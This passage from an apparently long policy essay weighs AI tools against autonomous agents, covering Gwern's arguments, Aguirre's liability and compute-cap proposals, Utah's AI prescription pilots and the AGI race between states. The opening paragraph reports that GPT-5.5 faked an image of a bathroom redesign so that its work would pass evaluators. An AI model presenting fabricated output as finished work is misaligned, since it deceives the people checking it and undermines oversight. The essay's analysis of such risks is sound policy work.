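In mid-2026 it would have been a mistake to drop even that final check. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.25%. Humans had therefore rejected at least 65% of the projects the judge approved. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom, which evaluators could catch only by opening the 3D model. Later models may well be better judges. But Gwern's prediction that human corrections will eventually do more harm than good, as they did in chess, had not yet come true for this kind of work.

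The index has no entry for a professional working with an AI adviser, so it does not compare agents with tools directly. It excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, where having a person in the process might help most. It also does not measure control. The agents worked inside virtual machines with limits on time and money, and evaluators scored only the work the agents submitted.

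There is also some evidence that people want agents. Meta's Muse is a personal assistant that acts through its user's accounts. OpenAI announced a rival, Dots, on 29 September. Dots are always on, and each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) explains that both products can access e-mails, logins and calendars.

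Dots were at first available only to subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan and to Europe, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Dots can browse the web, send e-mail and buy things without waiting for a request. Cost was their main constraint for a while. An OpenAI executive had called them "compute-heavy" and said that a mass release would need more efficient models. The company now says its GPT-6.2 Sol model handles the more demanding everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reportedly expects to burn through $45 billion this year, so the lower price may reflect competition for customers more than the profitability of agents.

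All this counts against the idea that the market would settle for advice-only tools. For years companies had been selling chatbots that could draft an e-mail, and OpenAI and Meta now compete to offer agents that can also send it. Forlini describes Muse as popular. Two of the world's largest technology companies clearly expect demand for agents, though a launch doesn't prove that people use them regularly.

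It counts much less against Tegmark. Someone who connects a calendar to a Dot but not a bank account has limited what it can do, much as Aguirre recommends, and may have all the control they want. Competition would be eroding control if companies pushed users to connect more accounts, removed the points at which an agent asks permission, or released models before they could control them. The record on early releases is mixed so far. TechSpot reports that OpenAI delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day before it unveiled Dots, and ran the agents on the existing GPT-6 Astra instead. Competition with Meta did not prevent that delay, but OpenAI still gave an existing model much wider powers, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

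### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's second argument is more ambitious. It begins with what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to do nothing except report its answers. The best performance in a larger set can't be lower than the best in a smaller set inside it:

best performance of any agent ≥ best performance of any tool

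An agent version of a program that reads X-rays could also order a second scan. The agent does better than the tool if second scans sometimes help, and equally well if they never do, because it then stops ordering them.

Gwern states that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless and runs long enough for the gains from experimenting to outweigh the losses. The proof also compares the best possible systems, which may not be the ones a developer gets for a given budget. A more serious gap is that "performance" leaves out the danger that an agent might act badly. Karnofsky wanted to forbid action because of that danger, and an agent that has learned not to order scans can still order them. The inequality, though true, won't persuade anyone willing to give up some performance for safety.

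His practical case rests on active learning, in which a program chooses the examples it learns from. For example, a ceramic might crack above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A program that chooses its tests begins at 500. If the sample cracks, the program tries 250 next, and otherwise 750. Each test halves the range, so about ten tests narrow it by a factor of 1,000 and locate the threshold to within one degree. A program that learns from tests at random temperatures needs roughly 1,000 results before any are likely to fall that close to the threshold. Locating it to one part in a million would take about 20 chosen tests or a million random ones.

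Few real problems are this simple. For experiments with noisy results, Gwern cites possible savings of 50% or more, which are valuable but far less than a hundredfold. An advice-only tool can also provide almost all of the benefit, because the program can choose good tests without running the furnace. It displays "test at 500 degrees", a technician heats the sample and types in the result, and they repeat this ten times. If the technician is too slow, the commercial argument for agents applies again.

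Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include a neural network's choice of which parts of a picture to concentrate on, how long to keep calculating, which examples to train on next, and how to design another network. He shows convincingly that such choices improve performance, but they are far from acting freely in the world. A program that picks the next photograph from a fixed collection cannot spend money or resist a shutdown, and neither Karnofsky nor Tegmark would have reason to ban it. Most of Gwern's technical evidence is of this kind, so it shows that a good tool will contain a lot of decision-making, but not that it has to be an agent.

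Gwern's historical example, AlphaGo, relied more fully on action. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in human games of Go, which made it about as strong as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that no human game contained. Gwern adds that programs trained only on human games can fail badly when an opponent plays a strategy too poor to appear in those games.

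Mistakes can build up. Suppose a program that imitates experts goes wrong on 0.1% of its moves in familiar positions. If one mistake never led to another, the program would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 moves. But a mistake can lead to an unfamiliar position, where the program makes more. In the worst case, the average total grows with the square of the number of moves, reaching up to 10 mistakes in 100 moves. An agent that has trained by acting has already met many of those positions and learned to recover. Gwern is right that a tool can be dangerous simply because it handles unfamiliar situations badly.

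However, AlphaGo explored moves on a simulated board, where a bad move had no consequences outside the game. Once trained, it could display its moves for a person to play. Developers who train a system by letting it act don't have to let it act after training, although Karnofsky's later worry remains that such a system may be unable to explain its advice.

YouTube is a more awkward example because the exploration involved people. Its engineers had used a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next. They replaced it with one trained by reinforcement learning, which takes account of how each recommendation affects later viewing. Gwern quotes one of them calling it "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years", partly because it could lead users towards a different state. He suspects that Google Maps has become an agent in a similar way, since Google keeps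 testing changes on drivers and measuring how they respond. That stretches the word "agent", because the drivers still do the driving and Google's staff still decide what to measure. YouTube, though, probably could not have made the same gain without letting its system act on viewers.

### Prediction and specialised services

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, and he does not insist on a human in the loop. He disagrees with Gwern about where their intelligence comes from. In his view, training a model to predict a huge fixed body of data is the most efficient known way to turn computation into intelligence. He estimated that developers used 99.9% of the computation for a model like GPT-3.5 to train it to predict the next piece of text. A little extra training then turned the model, which he calls an "intelligence forklift", into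 a useful chatbot.

That figure is out of date. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, write and test code, and operate a computer. But training still begins with prediction on an enormous scale, and even Gwern calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Current models partly support both views. Prediction gives them broad knowledge, and practice at acting makes them much better at long tasks.

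Barak's point is a good reply to the claim that a system must act to become intelligent, but it gives no reason to expect that tools will stay tools. If most of the resources go into building a predictor that has no goals of its own, then turning the predictor into an agent takes little extra work. Gwern came to a similar conclusion after seeing GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text but could already imitate an agent. A company that owns an excellent adviser therefore has most of what it needs to sell an agent, and commercial pressure leads it to build the remaining parts.

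Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the economy will come to rely on many specialised AI services, each with a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. He says developers can use reinforcement learning to build these services without combining them into one general agent. Nick Bostrom had argued the opposite in *Superintelligence*, in a passage Gwern quotes. He thought it infeasible to write special software for every job, since some jobs would change before the software was finished.

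So far the market has favoured general models, which fits Bostrom's argument. Customers use one model for tax questions, programming and holiday bookings, and the Remote Labor Index tests the same model on floor plans and sound effects. General models have even started to outperform specialised ones at the tasks they were built for. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's report that, on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 outperformed most systems built specifically to control robots.

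Cost pushes companies to divide work among models, though not in the way Drexler described. Forlini reports that OpenAI sends different Dots tasks to different models so that its most expensive model does not handle all of them. Anthropic likewise recommends smaller models for routine work. These cheaper models are still general, and one becomes an agent when a customer gives it access to an inbox.

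## Whether rules can keep AI under human control

Most defenders of tools accept that competition rewards agents, but reply that the law can change what competition rewards. American law, for example, makes companies that transport petrol or explosives pay for accidents even when nobody was careless, so they gain little by using cheaper tankers that are more likely to leak. Aguirre cites this as a precedent for AI. He wants AI companies to bear the risks of the most dangerous systems, which now fall mainly on the public.

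### Aguirre's measures

Strict liability would apply to anyone who creates or runs a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable, the combination at the centre of Aguirre's diagram. A victim would have to show that the system caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could claim the whole loss from any one of the responsible companies, leaving them to divide the cost among themselves. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

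Other developers could claim a safe harbour, which would return them to ordinary liability for negligence. They would have to satisfy an agency or an accredited auditor that their system is weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. A system that uses less than a tenth of the computation Aguirre would allow could qualify on that basis alone.

The safe harbour for passive systems covers only those with very little ability to act without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". A capable chatbot that becomes an agent when a customer connects it to an inbox would not qualify. The requirement closes an obvious loophole but also excludes most of the best general models. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

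Aguirre would back up liability with two compute caps. Developers could use at most 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model, more than anyone had used by March 2025, and at most 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second to run it. He roughly equates the second cap to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster working at that speed would reach the training cap in 116 days. Developers would have to report any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train.

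Regulators would then approve systems in tiers. In the table below, a safety case is a developer's documented argument that its system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
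| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a bounded risk, with an off-switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

Aguirre already classed OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence in early 2025. The models behind today's general agents would presumably fall under RT-3, so the scheme, like Tegmark's, would take many current products off the market.

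The caps also become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at that rate, a task that once took 10<sup>27</sup> operations would take about 10<sup>25</sup> after five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the caps, and each reduction would affect more companies.

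### What liability can preserve

An invented example shows how liability might work. A company's AI agent installs software updates for its clients, and an engineer checks each update. Each check costs $20 and prevents an average of $50 in harm, mostly to the clients' customers. Few of them sue, so the company bears only 10% of the harm. If it drops the check, it saves $20 per update and pays $5 more in damages, and a rival that keeps its engineers will struggle to match its prices. If the law makes the company bear more than 40% of the harm, dropping the check costs it more than the $20 it saves, so it keeps the engineer even without a regulator's order.

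Suppose the agent then improves until the check prevents only $5 of harm. Even a company that pays for all the harm it causes will not spend $20 to avoid a $5 loss, and by ordinary cost-benefit standards it is right not to. Liability therefore keeps people involved only while their work costs less than the harm it prevents. Society needs a separate rule if it also wants engineers who could take the work back when the agent fails.

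Very large harms cause a different problem, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose the check also removes a one-in-a-billion chance, per update, of a power failure that costs $100 billion. That adds $100 to the expected harm the check prevents, so the check is now worth $105 to the public. But for a company with $2 billion in assets, the disaster adds only $2 to its expected costs, bringing them to $7, and it still drops the check. Compulsory insurance might cover a power failure, but no insurer could cover the loss of control over AGI, and courts might no longer exist to hear the claim.

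Aguirre accepts much of this. He expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines that large companies barely notice, and he writes that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks. He still wants liability addressed first because legislators could clarify it quickly. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law.

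### Tying responsibility to autonomy

Lawyers have a more immediate reason to revise liability law. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the rules for regulated work assume that people control the technology they use, so the law can hold them responsible for what the technology does. If an AI makes and carries out decisions by itself, its user may be responsible for actions that the user neither wanted nor expected.

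FLI's *A Better Path for AI*, Aguirre's essay series from May 2026, is meant to turn the principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration into law and engineering. The launch note, which the blog Donline (2026) reposted, describes an "autonomy-responsibility framework" that gives companies a commercial reason to choose controllable tools over autonomous agents. In the software example, the maker of an agent that installs unchecked updates would have to include the $50 of expected harm in its price. A client could instead buy a tool and pay an engineer $20 to make the decisions, which would be the better buy until the agent became much safer. FLI's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, an interview with Aguirre about the essays, adds external guardrails and limits on access, which matter most for harms that no company could pay for.

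The think tank interface proposes a similar scale. Responsibility would start to move from users to developers at the middle levels of autonomy, and developers would bear more of it at the highest level, where users have little control. Interface expects this to encourage developers to build approval steps and live monitoring. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already works somewhat like this. When an authorised car is driving itself, the company behind the system is answerable for how it drives, rather than the person in the driver's seat.

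*Acting with AI* (2026) comes close to reversing Aguirre's scheme. It argues that strict or product liability fits pure tools most cleanly, since a court can treat a faulty tool like any other faulty product. Cases are harder when a person and an AI share decisions over a long period, because the court has to ask whether the person could exercise real judgement. Courts would have to ask the same question under Aguirre's scheme, because if having a human in the loop lowers liability, companies will be tempted to employ someone to click "approve" 400 times an hour. Aguirre himself worries about the human's role being reduced to clicking "yes, go ahead".

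### Utah's AI prescribers

Utah is testing how far to loosen control of AI in medicine. In December 2025 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as hypertension and diabetes. Under Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the system can renew only what a patient has already been prescribed. Doctors review its output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

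In October 2026 the state went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

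This could be the kind of regulation that Tegmark and Aguirre want. The task is narrow, the state decides which drugs the AI may prescribe, and the company has to show good results under supervision before it gets more freedom. But the early evidence is thin. If doctors found no serious mistakes in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If they found none in 500, the upper limit would fall to about 0.6%. That is probably low enough for acne cream, where a bad choice rarely does lasting harm, but not for a drug that can cause internal bleeding.

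Utah's pilots also look like tools becoming agents with official permission. Within a year, the state went from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it write new ones, and in both pilots doctors stop approving decisions in advance after a set number of patients. Fortune (2026) reports that doctors' groups warned that the first pilot put patients at risk. Officials defended it partly as a way to cut costs. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. That would pay for very little of a doctor's time, so having doctors review every renewal again would threaten the business.

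The better test of control is how Utah responds when a review finds a serious mistake. If the state brings back advance approval or shortens the list of drugs, people are in charge of the system even though most prescriptions reach patients without a doctor seeing them first. If patients and clinics depend on the service so heavily that the state can't restrict it, the state will have given up control one approval stage at a time.

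### Competition between states

Utah can set conditions for a company that wants to do business there, but no government can impose conditions on a rival power. Tegmark responds in *The Hopium Wars* that the competition to build AGI is a "suicide race", not an arms race, because whoever builds it first will lose control of it, and everyone else will suffer too. Aguirre similarly describes a contest between the United States and China to decide "which nation superintelligence gets first".

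Whether a country should hold back depends on how likely it thinks this is. Suppose two countries each choose either to race to build AGI or to hold back, with these invented payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 0. A country that builds AGI first and controls it gains 20, while its rival loses 40. If both race and the winner keeps control, each country is equally likely to win, so its average payoff is −10. If anyone loses control of AGI, both countries lose 100. The table gives one country's average payoff.

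| Chance of losing control | This country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −43 |
| 5% | Race | 14 | −14.5 |
| 30% | Hold back | 0 | −58 |
| 30% | Race | −16 | −37 |

If the danger is 5%, each country does better to race whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Above about 17%, a country does best to hold back if its rival also holds back. But if its rival races, it still does better to race too, unless a second racer makes the outcome much more dangerous. At 30%, a country should hold back only if it is at least 57% sure that its rival will. At 60%, it needs to be only 19% sure.

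Tegmark can therefore weaken the race by convincing governments that the danger is high, even if they do not trust each other much. But each government acts on its own estimate of the danger. If one puts it at 5%, it will race, and a rival that puts it at 30% will then race as well.

People who fear a rival's dominance more than a loss of control make this argument from the other side. Under Amodei's "entente", democracies would use their lead to deter their adversaries and would offer those adversaries a share of the benefits. China also fears a rival's dominance. As LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* explains, a rival with overwhelming superiority in AI could threaten Chinese sovereignty, so American limits on chips give China reason to seek progress through algorithms that need fewer chips. Those algorithms would also weaken a cap on computation.

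Tegmark answers that a country cannot dominate anyone with a machine it does not control. The American and Chinese governments both want to stay in power, so he expects each to restrain its own companies. This argument is convincing if loss of control is close to certain, but much less so to a government that thinks its own engineers have a good chance of keeping control, particularly if it thinks its rival's engineers are careless.

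Verification would help governments that want to limit AI development but don't trust each other. A handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them, so inspectors would have few places to watch. Aguirre suggests that inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is. A monitoring station would send the chip a signed message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be within 1,500 kilometres of the station.

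### Other ways to hold the line

In speeches at the United Nations in September 2026, several world leaders called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Karnofsky's opponent in 2012. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and monitor clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips. It would also stop research that leads towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient algorithms. Banning this research would address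 the weakness in Aguirre's caps, but inspectors would have to watch researchers as well as data centres, and ideas are far easier to hide than large clusters of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman suggested basing the limits on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Unlike a compute cap, a limit on perplexity would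 still work if developers found better algorithms, because perplexity is measured on the resulting model.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. Most importantly for anyone who prefers tools, he argued that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A badly chosen limit could therefore produce more capable agents.

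*AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and colleagues, is a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which relies on deterrence as well as trust. Making all research public is hard to reconcile with the limits Aguirre wants on the release of powerful models.

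The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, has published a scenario for 2035 in which people rely on tool AI and have not built AGI. It consulted Aguirre and the economist Anton Korinek, among others, and notes that the scenario combines many views and that no contributor necessarily endorses it. Because the scenario describes a goal, it provides little evidence that governments could reach it. At the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance would fall nearly ten-thousandfold between 2025 and 2035. Governments that relied on compute caps would have to keep tightening them for a decade, while voters and companies saw what they were giving up.
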